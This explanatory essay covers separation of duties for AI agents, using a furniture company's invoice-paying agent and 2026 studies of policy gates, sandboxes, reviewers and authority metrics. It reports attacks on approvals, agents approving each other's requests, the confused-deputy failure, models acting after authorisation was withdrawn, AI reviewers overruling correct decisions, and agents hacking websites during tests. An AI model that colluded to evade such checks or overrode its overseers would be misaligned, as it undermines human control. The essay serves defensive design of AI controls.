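# Separating the evaluator of an AI agent's work from the party that can act

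## Owners, agents, evaluators and the power to stop

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, changing files, sending messages or making payments. A large language model usually chooses each step. The agent's owner is the person or organisation that builds or operates it and benefits when it works. An agent can do its work badly, so it needs an evaluator, which may be a person, an organisation or another AI model, and someone must also be able to stop it.

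The team that runs an AI agent could also grade its work and decide when to switch it off, and in a small company that is probably the easiest arrangement. Older fields that handle money or danger, such as auditing, drug trials and rocketry, have often split these roles and let the evaluator stop the work but not do it. It is still unclear how far that practice carries over to AI agents, and what goes wrong when an agent's owner also owns, pays or chooses its evaluator. Both questions apply during a run, meaning one stretch of an agent's work on a task from instruction to finish or stop, and in the larger decision to train, release or keep using a system.

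### Seven powers in one payment

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent opens emailed invoices, matches each to a purchase order and a delivery note, enters the payment in the accounts and prepares the instruction to the bank. A finance manager owns the agent. She chose it and set it up, and her department's costs fall when it works quickly. A reviewer, an evaluator who judges single actions or a run while the work is still under way, checks payments before the money leaves. A gate between the agent and the bank, a mechanism outside the agent, lets approved payments through and holds back the rest.

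Paying an invoice looks like a single act, but it draws on at least seven powers, and the company can give each to a different party or several to the same one:

- Proposing: drafting the payment, with its amount, date and account number.
- Approving: deciding that this payment may go ahead.
- Executing: sending the instruction to the bank.
- Recording: keeping the log of what the agent proposed, who approved it and what the bank paid.
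- Evaluating: judging whether a payment, or a month of payments, was right.
- Halting: stopping a payment or stopping the agent.
- Restarting: letting stopped work resume.

Approval and halt authority, the power to stop, are easy to confuse because both allow a reviewer to keep money from going out. But if the reviewer is away, a payment that needs his approval waits, while one he can only halt goes through. Evaluating needs no other power, so an outside auditor who reads the log in January can conclude that a December payment was wrong without having been able to prevent it.

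How effective a halt is depends on who can restart the agent. If the manager can restart it without anyone else's approval, the reviewer's halt lasts only until she notices it. A reviewer who corrects the account number himself and sends the money goes beyond halting the agent and overrides it, replacing its decision with his own. He has then proposed, approved and executed a payment that nobody else has checked.

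### Why a wrong action is worse than a wrong answer

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) argues for outside controls on agents because people can correct a chatbot's answer before anyone acts on it, whereas an agent that errs has already acted. Suppose a forged email tells a company that its timber supplier has changed banks. If a chatbot wrongly called the email genuine, a clerk could still ring the supplier before paying, but an agent with access to the bank would already have paid. The damage grows with the agent's privileges, meaning what the surrounding systems permit it to do. Restricting those privileges also makes the agent less useful, because they are the reason for having one.

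An agent removes the pause between an error and the harm it causes. A check on its work therefore has to come before the action, or soon enough afterwards to undo it, and much depends on who can approve or halt the action at that moment. The contrast with chatbots is not absolute, since people do act on chatbot answers without checking them, and some agent actions can be reversed. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, and a company can restore a deleted file from a backup.

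Such a check is still needed when everything the agent reads is carefully screened. Jing points out that an action can be dangerous even when every input was trustworthy. An agent with a legitimate goal may still try to delete a protected file or reuse an earlier approval. At the furniture company, the agent might pay a genuine invoice twice, and screening would find nothing wrong with the invoice.

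### Separation of duties, from ledgers to computers

Long before computers, accountants addressed this problem through separation of duties, the rule that no single party controls every step of a sensitive operation. In a handbook for small local governments, the Washington State Auditor's Office illustrates the risk with an employee who takes a customer's cash, fills out the deposit slip, takes the deposit to the bank and reconciles the monthly statement. If some of the cash goes missing, only that employee is in a position to notice.

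The Association of Corporate Treasurers has a tighter definition: no employee should be in a position both to commit and to conceal a fraud or an error in the usual course of work, whether deliberately or by accident. The part about concealment matters most. An employee under this rule can still steal, but someone else will be checking whether the money is there. The rule also covers honest mistakes, which makes it convenient for AI agents, because a company can apply it without first deciding whether an agent that paid the wrong account was deceived, careless or malicious.

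It is hard to say when the rule began. Sangster traces double-entry bookkeeping, in which each transaction is recorded twice so that the books must balance, to moneychanger-bankers in twelfth-century northern Italy, and finds that it covered whole businesses by the end of the thirteenth century. Double entry adds a second record but does not require a second person. The old English Exchequer, which collected the Crown's revenue, divided the work between offices. One office charged an official with what he owed, and another took in his money. The teller who received the money was also separate from the court that issued the receipt, so the official could not arrange with one clerk to settle for less than was due.

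Computers threatened this arrangement by putting all the books in one place. According to *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, banks began to computerise their bookkeeping in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Anderson notes that someone with full control of the machine may be able to change two or more records together so that the books still balance.

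*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them is separation of privilege, which holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that opens for whoever holds a single key. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with this observation in 1973. Different programs, organisations or people can hold the two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command. The principle is narrower than the accountants' rule of separation of duties, because it requires two parties for a single act, whereas separation of duties divides the successive steps of an operation among several parties.

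Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, that access should rest on permission rather than exclusion, applies when the reviewer is out at lunch. A mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people notice quickly, whereas one that excludes tends to fail by allowing access, which can go unnoticed in normal use. By this reasoning, requiring a reviewer to approve each payment is safer than only letting the reviewer stop one, though it delays payments.

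The accountants' version entered computer security in 1987, through a paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney. They argued that military security was mainly about keeping secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error in their records. They proposed that users should change data only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent, and that different people should carry out the steps of an operation. In a purchase, for example, one person authorises the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorises the payment. Anyone who could do all four could pay a fictitious supplier for goods that never came. Clark and Wilson also held that whoever certifies a procedure should not be able to run it, which is close to the idea of an evaluator who cannot act.

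In October 1987, several computing and security bodies, including part of the US National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), sponsored a three-day workshop to respond to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), the catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies draw on, includes separation of duties as control AC-5. The control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating and to define access to its systems accordingly, but leaves the choice of duties to the organisation. Its aim, according to the discussion reprinted in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, is to limit the abuse of authorised privileges and to reduce the risk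 of "malevolent activity without collusion". Staff who administer access should therefore not also administer the audit. The latest release of the catalogue, 5.2.0 of 27 August 2025, revised other controls but not AC-5, according to the list of changes in NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which gives the discussion in full, also says that breaches of the rule can span several systems, so organisations should consider all of those systems together. For example, the furniture company's email system lets the invoice agent read invoices, its accounts system lets the agent edit supplier details, and its bank lets the agent pay. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they allow the agent to change where the money goes and then send it.

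The rule does not prevent collusion, and AI agents may make collusion easier. Two people who collude have to agree to do wrong and trust each other to keep quiet. Jing quotes an industry analysis, according to which the rule works because a human cannot approve their own request, while agents can, "by routing through each other". If the furniture company replaced its reviewer with a second agent that took instructions from the first, the log would show two names although only one party was in control. NIST has a project to adapt its catalogue to AI, which was renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* in October 2026. That month, the project's page still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems only as proposed use cases.

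### Independence of authority, judgement and interest

Separation of duties mostly determines who can do what. People who ask for an "independent" evaluator often want more than that, and "independent" can mean three different things.

Independence of authority depends on who can act. The furniture company has it if the reviewer can hold a payment but has no login for sending one, and the agent can draft a payment but cannot release it through the gate.

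Whether a verdict is independent depends on whose evidence and reasoning it rests on. When the forged email about the timber supplier comes in, the agent may attach the note "new bank details verified" to the payment. A reviewer who approves the payment after reading only that note adds no information. He could make his own judgement by calling the supplier on the number in last year's contract.

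Independence of interest depends on who pays, owns or promotes the evaluator. A reviewer who reports to the finance manager, and whose pay she sets, has a reason to approve payments without proper checks when her monthly figures are due. AI evaluators face the same pressure because they sign contracts with the companies whose systems they judge. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, describing what she hears from evaluators: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back ...". Her second-hand account suggests that some evaluators feel this pressure, but it does not establish that any of them softened a finding.

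An evaluator can have one of these and lack the others. An audit firm hired by the finance manager may gather its own evidence and have no access to the bank, but still want next year's contract. A second AI model built on the same underlying model as the agent has no contract to lose and may have no power to pay, but the email that fooled the agent may well fool it too. AC-5 mainly addresses authority, because it operates through access to systems. NIST's catalogue has separate entries for independent assessors and for dual authorisation, the two-key arrangement.

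### What a halt reaches

Halts also differ in scope. If the reviewer holds one payment, only that supplier waits. Stopping the run also delays the rest of the day's invoices, but the agent can start again tomorrow with the same weakness. Ending the deployment, which is the company's standing use of the agent across many runs, removes the weakness but leaves no one to pay the invoices. The finance manager or someone above her will normally make that decision, and the finance manager may have the most to lose from it.

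If the fault lies in the AI model underneath the agent, other companies that use the model have it too. Nobody at the furniture company can do much about that, but the model's developer can halt a release, the step that makes a system available to customers, or a training run, the long computation that produces or changes a model. Neither halt affects systems already in use. The developer can keep using an unreleased model in-house, and its earlier models remain in place after it stops a training run.

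Agents can also do harm before they are released. Jefferson Public Radio reports that in 2026, AI agents being tested for their ability to hack carried out a series of high-profile attacks on business and government websites. In a case like the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, halting the release would have come too late, so someone had to be able to stop the test itself.

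The people who see the evidence for one of these decisions often cannot see the evidence for another. The invoice reviewer knows that a supplier's account number changed on Tuesday but not how the developer trained the model, while an evaluator at the developer may know the model's test results but never see an invoice. A company that lets its reviewer hold payments therefore still has to decide who may withdraw the agent altogether and who may bring it back.

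## How proposing, approving, executing and auditing are split within one agent run

The furniture company can keep its agent from paying invoices on its own authority by dividing the work within each run among four roles. In Jing's version, a planner drafts each action, a policy gate decides whether to approve it, an executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor reads the log. Jing built this for an agent that changes files and runs commands on a Windows computer, but a payment can go through the same steps.

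### One invoice, four roles

Suppose the timber supplier sends an invoice for £4,200. The invoice agent is the planner. It reads the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery note, and produces a payment request with the supplier's name, account number, amount, date and invoice number. It has no login at the bank, so the request moves no money. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes the same restriction for agents that use payment and refund tools. In its design, the model never holds the credentials, so a confused or deceived model can request a payment but cannot authorise it.

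The policy gate checks the request against the company's payment rules. Jing's gate is an ordinary program with a file of 17 rules, and it makes its decisions without a language model. It can allow an action, refuse it or ask a person. The furniture company's rules might allow payments under £5,000 to a supplier whose account number has not changed, refuse any payment without a purchase order, and send everything else to the reviewer. If he does not answer in time, the gate refuses the request. The gate cannot draft or send a payment, and its approval is only a record for the executor to check.

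The executor receives the request and the approval. It holds the bank login, which makes it the most dangerous of the four roles, so the company gives it no discretion. It confirms that the approval is genuine, matches the request and is still unused, then sends the payment and records the bank's receipt. It cannot change the amount or pay a request that has no approval.

The auditor receives the log of requests, verdicts, payments and receipts, and lists any discrepancies, such as an approved payment with no receipt. It runs on a schedule, so it usually finds a wrong payment only after the money has been sent. It cannot approve a payment, stop one or alter the log.

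### What keeps the roles apart

The gate can approve or reject a request only if it can determine what the request would do. If the planner wrote "please settle the timber bill as usual", the gate would have to guess the amount and the account. A typed request avoids this because it is a form with fixed fields, each accepting only one kind of entry. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, illustrates the difference with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in a sentence, and the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket for a flight from the wrong airport. When the chatbot has to submit a form instead, the fields for airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent stops and asks.

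A complete form can still contain false information. As *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) points out, a rule-based gate that relies on an agent's false account of the facts will reliably return a false verdict. If the furniture company's rule depends on whether the supplier's account number has changed, the gate should check the accounts system instead of relying on the agent's report.

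The approval also has to apply to one exact payment. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, find a precedent in the European rules for remote payments, under which the code a payer enters is valid only for a specific amount and payee. Jing gets the same effect with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact contents of a file. The gate stores the hash when it approves a request, and the executor calculates it again just before acting. If someone has changed a digit of the account number, the two hashes differ and the executor refuses. With the executor's check added, Jing's system blocked 90.3% of attacks on approvals, up from 61.3%. Products on the market often lack such a check. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents, and in four of the eight where they could test this point, the action could still change after approval.

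Jing's executor marks each approval as used so that the same approval can't pay the supplier twice. Before Jing added this rule, the system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and afterwards it blocked all of them. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that the supplier could still be paid twice under two separate approvals. If the bank's reply gets lost, the agent finds no receipt and requests the payment again. The gate may then issue a new approval for the same invoice, which the single-use rule won't block because that approval hasn't been used. To prevent this, the company has to record that it has paid the invoice, whichever approval it used.

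Approvals can also go out of date. The agent might read the finance manager's approval at eleven and still be preparing the payment at noon, when the manager withdraws the approval because the timber arrived damaged. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested how five AI models handle such changes when their instructions state the authorisation rule. Timely notice of the change prevented nearly all unauthorised effects with three of the models and fewer with the other two. Without notice, all five mostly finished the task, even when they could have found the change by checking. The executor therefore needs to check that the approval still stands at the moment it sends the money.

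None of these checks would help if the agent could edit the policy file or the log, because it could then raise the £5,000 limit or delete the evidence. Jing keeps the gate, the policy and the log where the agent cannot write to them. *The AAM/5C Model* does the same with its policies and requires two people to sign each one.

Protecting the log from the agent does not guarantee that the log is complete. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight processes the loss reached 31.32%. With that many records missing, an auditor could not tell whether a payment was never approved or its approval was lost from the log. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses, but each entry then took about four and a half times as long. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identity in the log, because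 otherwise nobody can tell which copy did what.

Finally, the system has to refuse to act when one of its own parts breaks, for example when the policy file is missing or new entries can't be written to the log. Jing deliberately broke such parts in 32 test cases, and the system refused to act in 87.5% of them. Refusals can also hide a fault, as when a programming error made Jing's gate reject every request of certain kinds, which looked like extra caution in the overall results. Jing found this error and three other defects by running tests, after design reviews had missed all four.

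### What the split achieved in Jing's tests

Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised dangerous operations, 31 attacks on approvals and the 32 deliberate faults. Jing tested eight variants of the system on these cases, from an agent with no controls to the full arrangement. The main measure was how many disguised operations got through, excluding five that could never have run.

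With no controls, 115 of the 117 attacks succeeded (98.3%). A gate that checked the text of each command cut the success rate to 43.6%, and the full four-role system cut it to 30.8%. The rate fell to 7.7%, or 9 attacks, when Jing added an operating-system sandbox. The sandbox limits which files a program may touch, and the computer enforces those limits regardless of the gate's result. For the furniture company, the nearest equivalent would be a daily limit that the bank sets on the account.

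The sandbox accounts for 27, or about a quarter, of the 106 attacks that the finished system stopped and the uncontrolled agent did not. That share depends partly on the order of the tests, because Jing added the sandbox last and its count excludes attacks that the gate had already caught. In a separate test with 88 disguised commands, switching the sandbox off let through 45 that it had stopped. Jing's results support having a gate outside the agent, but a good part of the safety came from the sandbox, which limits the agent without depending on anyone's approval.

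The full system also refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The gate wrongly refused none of them, but it approved some that the sandbox then blocked, because the sandbox covered a smaller area of the computer than the rules did. Making the two cover the same area might prevent many of these refusals. With only 54 tasks, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

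Jing also tried the simpler alternative of telling a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models from different families each judged 150 of the cases five times, and together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Jing's headline results count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. A model that stopped to ask, as instructed, could therefore be counted as permitting the operation. The 78.1% applies to a system where only the agent answers such requests, and a company with an attentive reviewer should do better. The models were also inconsistent. All five judgements agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model, whereas a rule-based gate returns the same verdict for the same request under the same rules.

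Jing's paper is a single-author preprint, and Jing designed both the system and the benchmark, so someone else needs to confirm the numbers. Most of the numbers also measure what the system would have permitted, because running every dangerous command for real would have damaged the test machine. Jing did run some of the disguised commands in a copy of the system. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) succeeded, close to the predicted 7.7%. But Jing's model of the sandbox had not predicted success for any of those five, so its predictions for individual commands were poor even if the overall rate is about right.

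### Measuring how many parties an action needs

Jing's tests show how often attacks get past one particular design. A company choosing between the settings of a product it has bought has a simpler question, which is whether the agent needs anyone else in order to act. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, offer a way to count this. (Their co-author Huihao Jing is a different person from Qishuai Jing, who built the four-role system.)

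They start from a list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and find the smallest group of parties that can bring about each one. Their example is a bank that owes a client compensation. If the case handler has no access to payments, no group can pay the client. If the handler has direct access, a group of one is enough, and if a payment reviewer must also approve, it takes two. Chen and colleagues then calculate three measures:

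- System Authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- Authority Separation is the average size of the smallest group, taken over the outcomes that the system can bring about.
- Principal Authority applies to one party. The party scores 1 for an outcome that it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other party, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can play no necessary part. Its Principal Authority is the average over the whole list.

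Giving the case handler direct access raises System Authority, and adding the reviewer raises Authority Separation.

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Anomaly's OpenCode) using a list of 599 outcomes. In the Codex setting where a person reviews requests, the agent could cause 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the person's approval. Authority Separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or about 1.47, and the agent's Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2) / 599, or about 0.76.

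| Setting | Outcomes within reach (of 599) | Average number of parties needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, a person reviews | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, a model reviews | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, a person confirms most actions | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, the same with a model reviewer added | 552 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, almost no confirmation by a person | 552 | 1.01 |
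| Gemini CLI, the same with a model reviewer added | 552 | 1.99 |
| OpenCode, building or planning | 537 | 1.00 |

Reviewers hardly changed which outcomes these systems could reach. Giving Codex full access added only two outcomes, but it raised the share that the agent could bring about alone from 53% to 100%. A setting's name can also be misleading. OpenCode's planning mode restricts how the agent edits files, yet the agent could still reach the same 537 outcomes as in building mode, all without anyone's help. Gemini CLI's planning mode cut the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76.

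In Codex's model-reviewed setting, the reviewing model could cause 134 outcomes by itself, so it was another actor as well as a check. A reviewer that can do more than halt the agent brings its own risks.

The counts show what is possible, but not how likely or harmful it is. A reviewer who approves everything unread counts as a full party, and so does a model reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the agent. A high score therefore means only that another party has to approve.

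### When agents approve one another

Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. Chen and colleagues distinguish separating authority, where an outcome requires the extra party, from replicating it, where the extra party can bring about the outcome alone. Codex can start helper agents that have the same permissions as the original, so each helper can also act alone. If the furniture company gave a second invoice agent its own bank login, both agents could make payments with no check on either.

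Having a second agent approve requests does not help if the first agent can get its own requests approved through that agent. Unlike a human approver, an approving agent may have no job to protect and no manager other than the requester, and it may know nothing about the payment beyond what the requesting agent has told it. In some systems, the requesting agent can create the approver and write its instructions.

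Reid and colleagues describe the underlying failure, which computer security calls the confused deputy. An agent that lacks permission for an action asks a permitted agent to take it, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. Reid and colleagues say language models are especially prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. If the invoice agent tells an approving agent that the finance manager has cleared a payment, the approval may rest only on that claim, but AuthorityLens would still count two parties.

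Jing's experiment didn't include collusion between agents, so its 7.7% figure can't be used to predict how the four roles would handle collusion. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent narrower permissions than the agent that delegated the task to it, and rechecking authority at every sensitive action. A message from another agent should never count as proof of permission.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) builds such limits into a runtime, the software that runs agents and connects them to their tools. Every L3M agent has a grant, a record of what it may do. A person issues the first grant. When an agent starts a helper, it can pass on only permissions it holds, and if it tries to pass on others, the runtime rejects the whole request. No agent can issue itself a grant or edit the one it has. For example, an invoice agent that may draft payments could start a helper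 to read scanned invoices, but it could not start one to approve payments, because it has no permission to approve them itself.

L3M's reviewer is a model without tools. It judges actions that the runtime can neither undo nor confine in advance. If its reply contains no clear verdict, or if the reviewer cannot be reached, the runtime treats the action as unsafe. The agent can then withdraw the action, choose a safer way to do the same work, or defend its choice. If the two models still disagree, a person decides. If nobody is available, the action is refused by default.

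Eisenach and colleagues tested this review on 37 computer tasks. It required about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed. Only 2.4% of the reviewed actions ended in a disagreement for a person to settle. Because these were ordinary tasks, the study did not measure how many harmful actions the review would catch.

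There are mathematical proofs for many of L3M's individual checks, including the rule that a helper's grant cannot exceed its parent's when the helper starts. There is an argument, but no proof, that the checks together make the system secure. A deceived agent can still do anything its own grant allows. By default, L3M agents can send messages only to their ancestors and descendants, which stops two helpers from arranging an approval directly. A helper can still mislead the agent that started it, which may have wider permissions.

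Under the rules for grants, a supervising agent that started both the invoice agent and the approving agent would need the rights to draft and to approve payments, which would put both powers back with one party. A person at the furniture company would therefore have to issue the two grants separately.

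## Why a reviewer may stop an agent but not act in its place

Suppose the furniture company's reviewer opens a payment to the timber supplier and sees that the agent has swapped two digits of the account number. He knows the right number from last year's contract. He can hold the payment, but somebody else has to correct it and submit it for review again. He might reasonably ask why he can't fix the number and send the money himself.

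He has a point about this payment, but he would have the same power over every payment, including those where he is the one making the mistake.

### What changes when the reviewer can act

If the reviewer can only stop payments, a wrong payment takes two failures, because the agent has to draft it and the reviewer has to miss it. If he can also send payments, one failure is enough. He might misread the contract or fall for the forged email himself. The company could appoint a second reviewer to check the payments he sends, but if she can also correct and send payments, someone has to check hers too. The company will keep needing another reviewer until it appoints one who cannot send payments, so it may as well start with one.

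Limiting the reviewer to stopping the agent also limits the damage from a bad reviewer. Suppose a thief steals the reviewer's login. With a stop-only login, he can hold up every invoice, but suppliers will start complaining within days. He can also let everything through, which leaves the company where it would be with no reviewer. He can't send money to his own account unless the agent proposes that payment, whereas a login that can override the agent would let him do it the same day.

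Acting also gives the reviewer work of his own to defend. If he entered a new account number in March, the April payments to that account depend on his entry, and reporting a mistake means reporting himself. Judging work that one did, designed or advised on is called self-review. A reviewer who only stops payments has much less to protect, though he may still be reluctant to admit that he delayed a supplier's payment for a week without cause. That is one reason to let someone else decide when a stopped payment resumes.

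A reviewer who gives advice can end up reviewing their own decision. If the reviewer rejects a payment with the note "use the account ending 4471" and the agent copies the number, the reviewer has in effect chosen the account. It would be safer for the reviewer to tell the agent that the number does not match the contract. The US President's veto works in much the same way. In *Federalist No. 73*, Hamilton describes it as a power of returning bills "with objections", which leaves Congress to write the next version.

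### Two checks in a row, or either one

Hamilton's 1788 essay, *Federalist 73*, also contains an early argument for a second check. He wrote that the more often people in different situations examine a measure, the smaller the danger of errors from haste or from a shared passion or interest. He also raised the objection that a power to prevent bad laws can be used to prevent good ones.

Two economists later put this trade-off into a model. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1986, compared two ways of arranging a pair of screens, meaning people or offices that accept or reject projects and sometimes get it wrong. Let p be the probability that one screen approves a particular project, and suppose the two screens judge independently. If both must approve, the project passes with probability p². If either one's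 approval is enough, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)². With screens that approve good projects 90% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, the results are:

| Probability of passing | One screen | Both must approve | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good project | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Bad project | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The furniture company's reviewer can stop payments but not make them, so a payment goes out only if the agent makes it and the reviewer lets it through. This puts the company in the middle column of results. If he could also pay invoices that the agent had turned down, the company would be in the last column, where a bad payment is nine times as likely to go out.

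The two rules differ only when the screens disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), or 0.18 for a good project and 0.32 for a bad one. If half of all projects are bad, the screens disagree on 32 bad projects for every 18 good ones, so rejecting all of these projects makes sense unless a good project gains much more than a bad one loses.

Stopping looks harder to justify for invoices. If only 2% of payments are wrong, about 28 of every 29 split verdicts concern a good payment. Rejecting them all would be worthwhile only if a wrong payment cost about 28 times as much as losing a good one. Stopping is still attractive because a held invoice can be paid later, whereas a rejected project in Sah and Stiglitz's model is lost. The case for stopping therefore depends heavily on whether the work can resume at a reasonable cost.

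Each additional screen adds less value. A third would cut the chance of passing a bad project from 0.04 to 0.008, but would also cut the chance of passing a good one from 0.81 to 0.73. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also weighs the gains from further evaluation against its cost.

The figure of 0.04 also assumes that each screen is as strict as it would be alone. When Sah and Stiglitz allowed each screen's standard to be chosen rather than fixed, the best standard was lower where both screens had to approve, because each standard was chosen with the other check in mind. If each screen let through 45% of bad projects instead of 20%, together they would pass about 20%, no better than one strict screen. A finance manager who tells her staff not to worry because the reviewer will catch mistakes may be losing the benefit of having him.

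### Stopping against correcting, in numbers

Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 payments in a month and 20 of them are wrong. The reviewer stops 18 of the wrong ones but also stops 49 of the 980 correct ones. If he can only stop payments, 2 wrong payments go out and 67 payments are delayed.

Now suppose the reviewer replaces all 67 payments at once with his own versions and gets 20% of them wrong. That adds about 13 wrong payments to the 2 he missed, so about 15 go out, compared with 20 if there were no reviewer. Most of the new errors replace payments that were correct, because 20% of the 49 correct ones is about 10.

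The replacements do avoid the delays, so the comparison depends on what a delay costs. Write W for the cost of a wrong payment and D for the cost of a delay:

- Stopping costs 2W + 67D.
- Replacing costs 2W + (0.20 × 67)W, which is 15.4W.

Stopping is cheaper when 67D is less than 13.4W, which means a wrong payment costs more than five times as much as a delay. The 67 cancels out, so the threshold depends only on how often the reviewer's replacements are wrong. If 2% of them are wrong, stopping is cheaper only when a wrong payment costs more than fifty times as much as a delay.

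A £4,200 transfer to a thief probably costs more than five late invoices, and perhaps more than fifty. But a reviewer who rings the supplier before each correction might get his error rate well below 2%, which would make the case for letting him correct payments quite good. The 20% is an assumption, and a company using this argument should measure its own rate.

The calculation also assumes that every delayed payment is eventually made correctly. Suppose instead that a clerk redrafts the 67 payments and gets 20% of them wrong, the same error rate as the reviewer's. If the reviewer checks her redrafts and again catches nine in ten wrong payments, only about one more wrong payment gets out, compared with 13 when he made the corrections himself. About 15 of the redrafts would be delayed a second time. The stop-only rule helps even if the clerk is no more accurate than the reviewer, because someone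 other than the person who drafted the payment still checks it.

### Reviewers that spoiled correct decisions

There is some experimental evidence that AI reviewers replace good decisions with bad ones. *Who May Overrule the Agent* (Ali, 2026) had two fairly small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, review a proposed choice among seven policies for a group of seven fictional people with different preferences. The right policy was the one that suited the group best among those close enough to the wishes of one protected person. In each of 96 tasks, the reviewer saw three proposals: the right policy, one that strayed too far from the protected person's wishes, and one that stayed close enough but was not the best available.

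Ali then applied two rules to the same reviews. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation took effect whenever the program could read it. Under a narrow rule, it took effect only if the reviewer supplied correct figures showing that the proposal broke the protection and that the replacement did not. Since the reviews were identical, any difference in outcome came from how much power the reviewer had.

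With broad override, each model made 85 of the 96 correct proposals worse. The narrow rule preserved all 96 by design, and when a proposal broke the protection, it found the best policy as often as broad override did. For the mediocre proposals, it missed only 2 improvements with Qwen and 6 with Mistral.

The results differed on a second set of tasks, which involved choosing public projects within a budget. Broad override still spoiled 57 of 96 correct proposals with Qwen and 39 of 96 with Mistral. But it also turned mediocre proposals into the best available choice, which the narrow rule forbade, in 49 cases with Qwen and 84 with Mistral. Averaged over equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, broad override was 15.6 percentage points better with Mistral and 2.1 points worse with Qwen, though the Qwen difference could be due to chance.

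The better rule depends on how often the original proposals are right. Leaving aside proposals that broke a constraint, the narrow rule did better in the budget tasks once the share of correct proposals passed 46% for Qwen or 68% for Mistral. An invoice agent that is right 98% of the time is far above both thresholds, although thresholds from artificial tasks may not carry over to real payments. A payment is also usually either right or wrong, whereas an agent that writes advertising copy may produce a lot of acceptable but mediocre work, which a reviewer who can only stop the agent can do little to improve.

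The first version of the test may have contributed to the problem by always asking the reviewer for a recommendation. Ali therefore ran a smaller test in which the reviewer could retain, replace or escalate the proposal. Qwen now kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the protection. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, each with something worse, so giving a reviewer the option to retain a proposal is evidently not enough to make it do so. Neither model escalated any case.

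Ali compared broad with narrow override and did not test a pure stop. Even the narrow rule lets the reviewer install a replacement, and when the rule blocks a replacement, the original proposal goes ahead. Under a stop, nothing goes ahead. If these reviewers had only been able to stop proposals and had objected to the same 85 correct ones, they would not have spoiled any of them, but 85 good decisions out of 96 would have been waiting for somebody to release them. The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer's corrections can do harm, but it did not measure how much harm stops would have done.

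### Who repairs what the reviewer stops

When a reviewer stops an agent, someone still has to finish the job. Two companies that sell coding agents have the agent itself do it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, describes a review mode for OpenAI's Codex in which a separate model approves or denies any action that would reach outside the agent's sandbox. The main agent is trained to finish the task, so it is under pressure to treat the need for approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

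Their illustration covers 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the reviewer saw the other 720. It approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Each denial comes with a reason, which the agent can use to decide what to do next. Seven denials are too few to draw much of a conclusion from, but Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent recovers from more than half of denials across internal use. Chen and colleagues found, however, that Codex's reviewing model can do more than stop actions.

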